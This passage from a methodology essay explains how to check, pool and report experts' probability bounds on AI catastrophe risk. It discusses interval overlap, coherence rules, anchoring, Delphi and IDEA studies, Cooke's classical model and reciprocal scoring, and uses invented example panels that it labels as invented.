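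If the bounds are read as betting prices, the expert with a lower bound of 3% would surely pay $3 for a ticket worth $100 if the catastrophe happens, and the expert with an upper bound of 1% would surely sell one for $1. Because of this gap, a third person could buy from the second expert, sell to the first and keep $2 whatever happens. In 1999, Nau proposed reconciling such differences by having experts bet directly with each other. When the intervals share a value, there is no price at which both experts are sure they want to trade.

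Two experts' intervals can fail to overlap even when the experts don't really disagree. They may have pictured different events or had different standards for "sure". Nau's nested intervals suggest a follow-up question for both: "Would you still rule out 2% if a great deal depended on it?" If either expert no longer rules it out, the gap was partly a difference in caution.

They may also have broken the problem down differently. A 1992 report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes exercises in which several teams analysed the same system. Once the teams used the same data and the same fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a large one, their highest and lowest estimates became nearly equal. Two AI experts could likewise work through the same chain of steps, such as a capable system, loss of control and mass deaths. If they still disagree, they can at least identify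 the step where they differ.

Overlapping intervals don't show that the experts are right. According to the report, there can be "good agreement on the wrong value", as when physicists stated uncertainties that were too small for constants such as the speed of light. AI experts can likewise agree on a wrong probability because they have read the same books. Overlap is also weak evidence if the experts conferred before giving their intervals. For *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards by standard and/or alternative processing methods*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave its experts nearly five weeks to state 52 probability ranges each, and they did not discuss their judgments at that stage.

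EFSA's template offered ready-made ranges such as 1–5% and 5–10%, though experts could choose others. Preset ranges make the overlap measure an unreliable guide to agreement, because two experts who believe 4.9% and 5.1% would pick neighbouring ranges and score zero, while two who believe 1.1% and 4.9% would pick the same range and score one.

Readers may also see conflict where the overlap check finds none. In *Conflict and Ambiguity*, Smithson had 395 adults compare pairs of interval estimates, and they saw conflict even when one interval lay inside the other and both had the same midpoint. Suppose one AI expert says 0.5% to 10% and another says 1% to 5%. The first accepts every value the second does, and the midpoints in log-odds are almost identical, but the overlap is only 0.53. The experts differ in how much they rule out, and a researcher who publishes their bounds should explain that.

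### Do the answers fit together?

Some mistakes show up only when an expert answers several questions, because her bounds for one event limit the bounds she can consistently give for other events. The table lists four rules, with invented answers that break them.

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| The upper bound for an event and the lower bound for its opposite add up to 100% | Catastrophe: at most 10%. No catastrophe: at least 80% |
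| Neither bound for extinction is above the same bound for catastrophe | Extinction: 1% to 5%. Catastrophe: 0.5% to 10% |
| Neither bound for a later deadline is below the same bound for an earlier one | By 2050: 1% to 5%. By 2100: 0.5% to 10% |
| Lower bounds for two events that can't both happen add up to no more than the lower bound for "one or the other" | First catastrophe before 2050: at least 0.3%. First catastrophe from 2050 to 2100: at least 0.4%. Either: at least 0.5% |

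The first three rules follow from what the bounds mean, as explained earlier. The rules for extinction and for deadlines both apply the principle that an event can't be likelier than anything it implies. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) includes this principle among the conditions for even a weak form of coherence. For the last rule, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) gives the example of someone who would pay 1/4 for a bet on each of two outcomes. That person would in effect pay 1/2 for the two bets together, so a lower price for the combined bet makes no sense.

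Some of these failures are more serious than others. An expert who gives at most 10% for catastrophe and at least 80% for its absence has given two upper bounds for catastrophe, 10% and 20%, and only has to choose between them. An expert whose lower bounds are 0.5% for catastrophe and 99.8% for no catastrophe has a worse problem. She would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe and $99.80 for one that pays $100 if there isn't, so she would spend $100.30 on a pair that always pays $100.

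The 13-rung ladder runs from 1 in 10,000 to 99 in 100, so an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe above 1 in 300 has no rung for the equivalent statement that the probability of no catastrophe is below 299 in 300. The question about no catastrophe therefore needs a mirrored ladder, with each probability p replaced by 1 − p.

According to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000), many studies have found that when people give single-number probabilities for two opposite events, the numbers add up to about 1. With three or more events, the total is often far above 1. An AI expert will therefore probably pass the check on opposites, perhaps by subtraction. A harder test is to ask her separately about catastrophe through loss of control, misuse and accidents, and then compare the answers with her bounds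 for catastrophe overall.

There is less evidence on lower and upper bounds. In Budescu and Du's *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, participants estimated the chance that a stock would reach a certain price, lower and upper bounds on that chance, and quantile intervals for the price. Their judgments were internally consistent. The design would suit an AI survey, because researchers could compare each person's probability of a milestone before 2045 with that person's interval for its date.

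Smithson and colleagues tested nested events with 103 students, who saw marbles drawn from a bag and gave a lowest and a highest percentage for marbles of a colour that had not yet come up. Both averages were higher for "any new colour" than for "orange", as they should be, since orange would be a new colour. Averages can hide individual mistakes, though, and some of the French students who bet on temperatures gave impossible bounds for nested events. People have some practice with questions about marbles, shares and the weather, so experts answering questions about 2100 may do worse.

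Passing the checks proves little about accuracy. Wright and colleagues relay the argument that coherence is to calibration what reliability is to validity in measurement. A bathroom scale that gives a different weight each time must be wrong at least once, but a consistent one may still be ten kilos out. The checks also favour vague answers, since an expert who says 0% to 100% for every event breaks none of the four rules.

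### Accept, ask again or report separately

The researcher should decide in advance what to do with each result. The limits below assume a ladder with rungs half a unit of log-odds apart.

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, two runs | Each bound moved by at most one rung, and the intervals share values | Accept |
| | A bound moved further, or the intervals share no value | Ask again; if the conflict remains, publish both runs |
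| Low-start and high-start arms | The confidence interval for each bound's shift lies inside the margin | Accept, and analyse the arms together |
| | Either confidence interval crosses the margin or lies outside it | Report the arms separately |
| Different experts | Some value lies in every interval | Accept, and name the shared values |
| | No value lies in every interval | Ask about the event, the standard for "sure" and the reasons; then report the disagreement |
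| One expert, related events | All four rules hold | Accept |
| | A rule fails by more than rounding can explain | Ask again |

The table does not include the overlap ratio. The ratio is useful as a description, but any cut-off, such as 0.5, would mean different things for narrow and wide intervals.

Reporting separately need not leave a policymaker without a result. In *Risks for animal and human health related to the presence of polychlorinated naphthalenes*, EFSA had judgments from three experts on exposure and three on toxicity, and it repeated its calculation for every combination of them. An analyst of AI policy could run the same calculation once with the low-start bounds and once with the high-start bounds, and see whether the recommendation changes. (Ways of pooling experts who disagree belong to the next section.)

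Asking again can bias the expert's answer, because the interviewer has to mention numbers. If the interviewer says, "You said 1% was too low and later that it was too high," the expert may settle near 1% just because she heard it again. A proposed correction is an even stronger anchor, since it seems to have the researcher's approval.

The same applies to fitted curves. In *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*, an EFSA facilitator asked the experts more about the values where they differed most, then showed them curves fitted to their joint answers. The experts had given values below 2 a 5% chance. The curve they preferred had a 90% interval that began at 2.81, so if that interval leaves 5% on each side, the curve gave values below 2 less than a 5% chance. An expert who approves a curve on a screen may not notice such a change.

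When an expert's answers conflict, the interviewer can first ask some other questions, then repeat the ones that produced the conflict in a new order, without quoting the earlier answers. If the answers still conflict, the interviewer shows the expert both in random order and asks for reasons before asking for a new number. The interviewer should calculate the failure rate from the original answers, because experts who have just corrected their answers will pass the checks even if they hadn't thought the question through.

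## Combining, testing and reporting the bounds

A policymaker who receives eight intervals usually wants a single interval. The rule for combining them determines how wide that interval is and whether it exists. The table applies five rules to the invented panel of eight.

| Pooling rule | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Average the bounds in log-odds | 0.48% to 7.7% | Bounds of an average expert, with equal ratios counting equally |
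| Average the bounds in percentage points | 0.85% to 12% | The same, but the highest answers count most |
| Take the median of each bound | 0.55% to 10% | Half the experts put each bound lower and half higher |
| Outer envelope | 0.1% to 30% | Every value that at least one expert accepts |
| Common range | None | Every value that all the experts accept |

One outlier can leave a panel with no common range. Adding an expert can widen the envelope but never narrow it, so a panel of 100 will tend to have a very wide envelope even if its members are no less sure than those of a panel of eight. One careless answer can also set either end of the envelope. In the invented panel, the 0.1% comes from experts who started low and the 30% from experts who started high, so the starting points may have produced part of the width.

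Averages are less sensitive to single answers, but they hide disagreement. In log-odds, the width of the averaged interval is the average width of the eight experts' intervals, wherever those intervals lie. If the expert who gave 0.1% to 1% lowered both bounds by one unit of log-odds, and the one who gave 3% to 30% raised both by one unit, the averaged interval would still be 0.48% to 7.7%. A reader could easily mistake that range for a consensus, although only one of the eight experts accepts every value in it.

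Log-odds averages can also be inconsistent when a survey covers related events. Suppose one expert gives upper bounds of 0.1% for a catastrophe through loss of control and 10% for one through misuse, while another gives the reverse. Both give 10.1% for the two together. Pooling in log-odds gives 1.0% for each cause but 10.1% for the total, even though the two causes add up to only about 2%. Averaging in percentage points gives 5.05% for each cause, which adds up to the correct total of 10.1%. Log-odds still suit a single rare event, but a researcher who wants a total should calculate it for each expert before pooling.

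### Pooling ranges for dates

Quantile intervals need an extra step if the experts chose their own confidence levels. The usual rule stretches or shrinks each side of the range in proportion:

new lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lower bound) × target / stated confidence

new upper bound = best guess + (upper bound − best guess) × target / stated confidence

An expert who gives 2034 to 2054 with 60% confidence and a best guess of 2040 gets an 80% interval of 2032 to 2059. The rule is crude. If her beliefs followed a bell curve, the range would have to grow by a factor of 1.52 instead of 1.33, and going from 50% to 90% confidence would take a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.8. The rule can also produce negative rates. A success rate of 0.2% to 5%, with a best guess of 1% and 60% confidence, gets a lower bound of −0.07% when rescaled to 80%, so small rates should be converted to log-odds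 before the formula is applied. Probability intervals for a single event have no stated confidence, so they shouldn't be rescaled.

Averaging the rescaled bounds can produce a badly misleading interval. Suppose one expert's 80% interval for a milestone is 2030 to 2036 and another's is 2050 to 2070. Averaging the bounds gives 2040 to 2053, a period in which both experts think the milestone is unlikely to occur. If each expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, they give this supposed 80% interval a probability of about 9% on average. It is better to average the experts' probabilities for each year and take the 80% interval from the combined curve. This gives about 2031 to 2067, which is wide because the experts disagree.

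### The second round of IDEA

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA procedure to estimate how much AI helps attackers. Each expert first estimates alone and writes down their reasons. Next, the organisers show the group its median answers and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements. The experts then revise their answers privately, with no obligation to agree, and the organisers combine the revised answers.

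Each expert sees the group's median just before making a second estimate, so the median may anchor that estimate. Moving towards it may be sensible, because colleagues know things that the expert doesn't. But if every expert moved a third of the way to the median in log-odds merely because they had seen it, the panel's spread would shrink by a third without anyone having learned anything about AI. Researchers could separate anchoring from learning by giving half the experts only their colleagues' reasons and the other half both the reasons and the median. They should at least publish the estimates from both rounds.

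### Nine experts on ransomware

The experts in this project saw a task from a hacking benchmark and assumed that it was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve. They then estimated, for example, how often criminals with that system would succeed at one step of an attack. For each estimate they answered the four-step question, giving their confidence in their range as the last step. That step makes sense here because somebody could in principle measure a success rate over many attacks.

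Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. They invited 43 specialists, of whom nine took part, and these nine covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses. Even that one scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each person. AI-simulated experts supplied the figures for the other eight scenarios.

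To pool the answers, a computer fits a curve to each estimate, then repeatedly picks an expert at random and draws a value for every step from that expert's curves. Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the disagreement between experts and can change the result. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each step a 20% chance of success while another gives each 80%. Averaging step by step gives 50% three times, or 12.5% for the whole attack. The experts' own totals are 0.8% and 51%, which average 26%.

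The human panel expected AI to raise total damage from these attacks by much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average. Each expert's correlation was between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overprecision, but an expert who disagrees with the group and gives a narrow range could also be right. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

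Neither paper reports testing whether the starting value influenced the experts' estimates. The experts could see a baseline, the estimated value without AI, and nobody varied it. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, so it didn't constrain every expert. The team acknowledges that a finished baseline model may have anchored the specialists who reviewed it.

The closest thing to a test involved one such reviewer. Murray and colleagues gave false values and false reasons for three of the 12 probabilities in a model, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, which the team takes as evidence that the review works. For one step, the original estimate was 50%, the false one was 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. The anchoring index is 10/35, or 0.29, if the reviewer would have said 50% without seeing any number, and zero if they would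 have said 60% anyway. Giving a second reviewer a falsely low number would have made the experiment much more informative.

### 272 experts and 100 points

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, a three-round Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and revise their answers after seeing each other's. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, each covering only the kinds they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming no additional safeguards and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

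The researchers pooled the answers by averaging the points. Without additional safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, and it fell to 12% with safeguards. All 24 risks stayed at or above 5%.

An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A wave of cybercrime could reach that threshold without killing anyone, so these percentages are not comparable with estimates of the probability that a tenth of humanity dies. The combined estimate also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. If 80 out of 100 experts say 2% and the other 20 say 50%, the mean is 11.6% and the median is 2%. The published 95% interval for the highest figure, 16.9% to 26.4%,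 covers only uncertainty about the panel's mean.

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the safeguards vague partly because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored people. But they don't report testing different starting points, and the form itself could have anchored the answers. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five boxes may put 20 in each, which is close to the highest figure in the study. An even split gives an average severity of 3.0 out of 5, and the top risks scored about 3.5, so the experts didn't simply do that. Still, the form may have pulled small probabilities up. The researchers could have checked this by splitting the top box in two for half of the experts, for instance at 100 million deaths, and seeing whether those experts put more points in the two boxes combined than the others put in the single box.

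In later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers and a form pre-filled with their own earlier answers. Pre-filling saves time but makes it easy to leave a number unchanged.

### Test questions with known answers

None of this shows whether the experts are good at the task. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes two tests for estimates of things nobody can observe. The estimator should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should get worse when someone removes relevant evidence.

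They applied the tests to panels of AI-simulated experts, which predicted how often a given AI agent would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For the two leading models in the study, the predictions correlated strongly with the real success rates (0.91 to 0.98), although the correlation fell below zero on two of the benchmarks when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. The ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Good best guesses therefore don't guarantee good bounds, so researchers have to test the bounds separately.

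The risk analyst Roger Cooke turned such tests into a pooling rule called the classical model. Experts give the 5%, 50% and 95% points of their beliefs about quantities whose true values the researcher knows or will soon learn. These points divide the possible values into four bins, and a perfectly calibrated expert's bins would contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. Here are three invented experts with 20 questions each.

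| | Truth below 5% point | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above 95% point | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Expert B | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Expert C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

An expert's weight in the pooled answer is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Expert C's 90% ranges contained the truth half the time, which is normal for people who give such ranges, but C would get almost no weight. On many panels, one or two experts would determine the result.

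Twenty questions are a weak basis for that much influence, especially if they concern next year's benchmark scores and the forecast concerns 2060. For milestone dates, a researcher could publish the pooled interval with both equal weights and Cooke's weights, and see whether they differ. The argument for weighting is even weaker for the probability of catastrophe, because someone can be well calibrated about quantities and still be unable to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

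### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a real test of this kind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and these covered subjects from renewable energy and nuclear weapons to AI benchmarks.

The experts and the superforecasters did about equally well overall, but the experts did better on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, a website with AI-written summaries, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the AI progress that actually occurred, while the superforecasters had assigned 9.7%. How bad these figures are depends on how many outcomes each question allowed, but the superforecasters were considerably more surprised by the speed of AI progress.

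Superforecasters underestimated AI progress on the benchmark questions, which is a reason to raise their long-run estimate of AI-caused extinction from 0.38% toward the experts' 3%, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 30% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause extinction by 2100, and a 1.3% chance that it causes extinction if so. Even if such AI were now certain, the estimate would rise only to 1.3%. Faster progress alone could raise the estimate to 3% only if the superforecaster had originally put the chance of such AI below about 13%. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which no benchmark question has tested.

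Errors on the AI questions are also correlated. Someone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have got most of them wrong, so they provide fewer independent tests than there are questions.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

When a question won't be resolved in time to score forecasts against the outcome, researchers can reward forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

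The method relies on everyone expecting the others to work hard. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, they have to do it too to win the prize.

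Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a group with no reward for accuracy. The researchers then had skilled forecasters rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, and found that the recommendations still looked sound in hindsight.

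Extending this to AI risk is harder. Superforecasters could expect each other to be accurate about near-term events because they had all seen evidence of that accuracy. AI experts have no such track record on catastrophe, and a forecaster who thinks the other team is biased will do best by predicting the bias. Predicting the other team's answer is even easier when there is a familiar number. If published estimates cluster around 5%, answering 5% is a good way to match the other team, whatever the forecaster believes.

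A survey could use the same method for bounds by asking each team to predict the other's median lower and upper bounds. This would not detect anchoring, because two teams that both started from 0.01% could predict each other's answers and score very well. The predictions would be more useful as a separate result, because they would show whether the experts know how far they disagree.

### What to publish

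Most of the problems above are invisible to a reader who sees only a pooled range. A report on a bracketing survey should therefore include:

- the exact wording of the event, its deadline and what makes a value too low or too high;
- how many experts the researchers invited, how many finished, and what kinds of expert they were;
- the method, the scale, the ends of the range, any examples and the first value shown;
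- how the computer assigned experts to arms;
- each arm's bounds, the shift between them with its confidence interval, and the margin that the researchers chose beforehand;
- how many experts accept each value, and whether any value lies in every interval;
- the answers before and after any discussion, and what the experts saw of each other's answers;
- the pooling rule and its scale, the result under at least one other rule, and the treatment of bounds beyond the ladder;
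- hit rates on test questions, next to the unadjusted bounds;
- the experts' main reasons for their bounds, and a file with every individual answer.

A results paragraph for the invented panel could read:

> Eight experts gave bounds on the probability that, within some five-year period ending before 2101, AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the people alive at its start. Each expert judged the lower bound too low and the upper bound too high to accept as their own probability today. The range between them has no confidence level. A computer randomly assigned four experts to start from 0.01% and four to start from 90%, and then narrowed the range by halving. Averaged in log-odds, the bounds were 0.23% and 3.1% after the low start, and 0.98% and 18% after the high start. The odds at the lower bound were 4.2 times as high after the high start (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 25, p = 0.20),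 and those at the upper bound were 6.8 times as high (p = 0.09). The panel is too small to show whether the starting point mattered. The two average intervals overlap from 0.98% to 3.1%. Six experts accept values between 1% and 3%, but no value lies in all eight intervals. Pooling all eight in log-odds gives 0.48% to 7.7%, and the outer envelope is 0.1% to 30%. Anyone who quotes either range should also quote the separate results for the two starting points.
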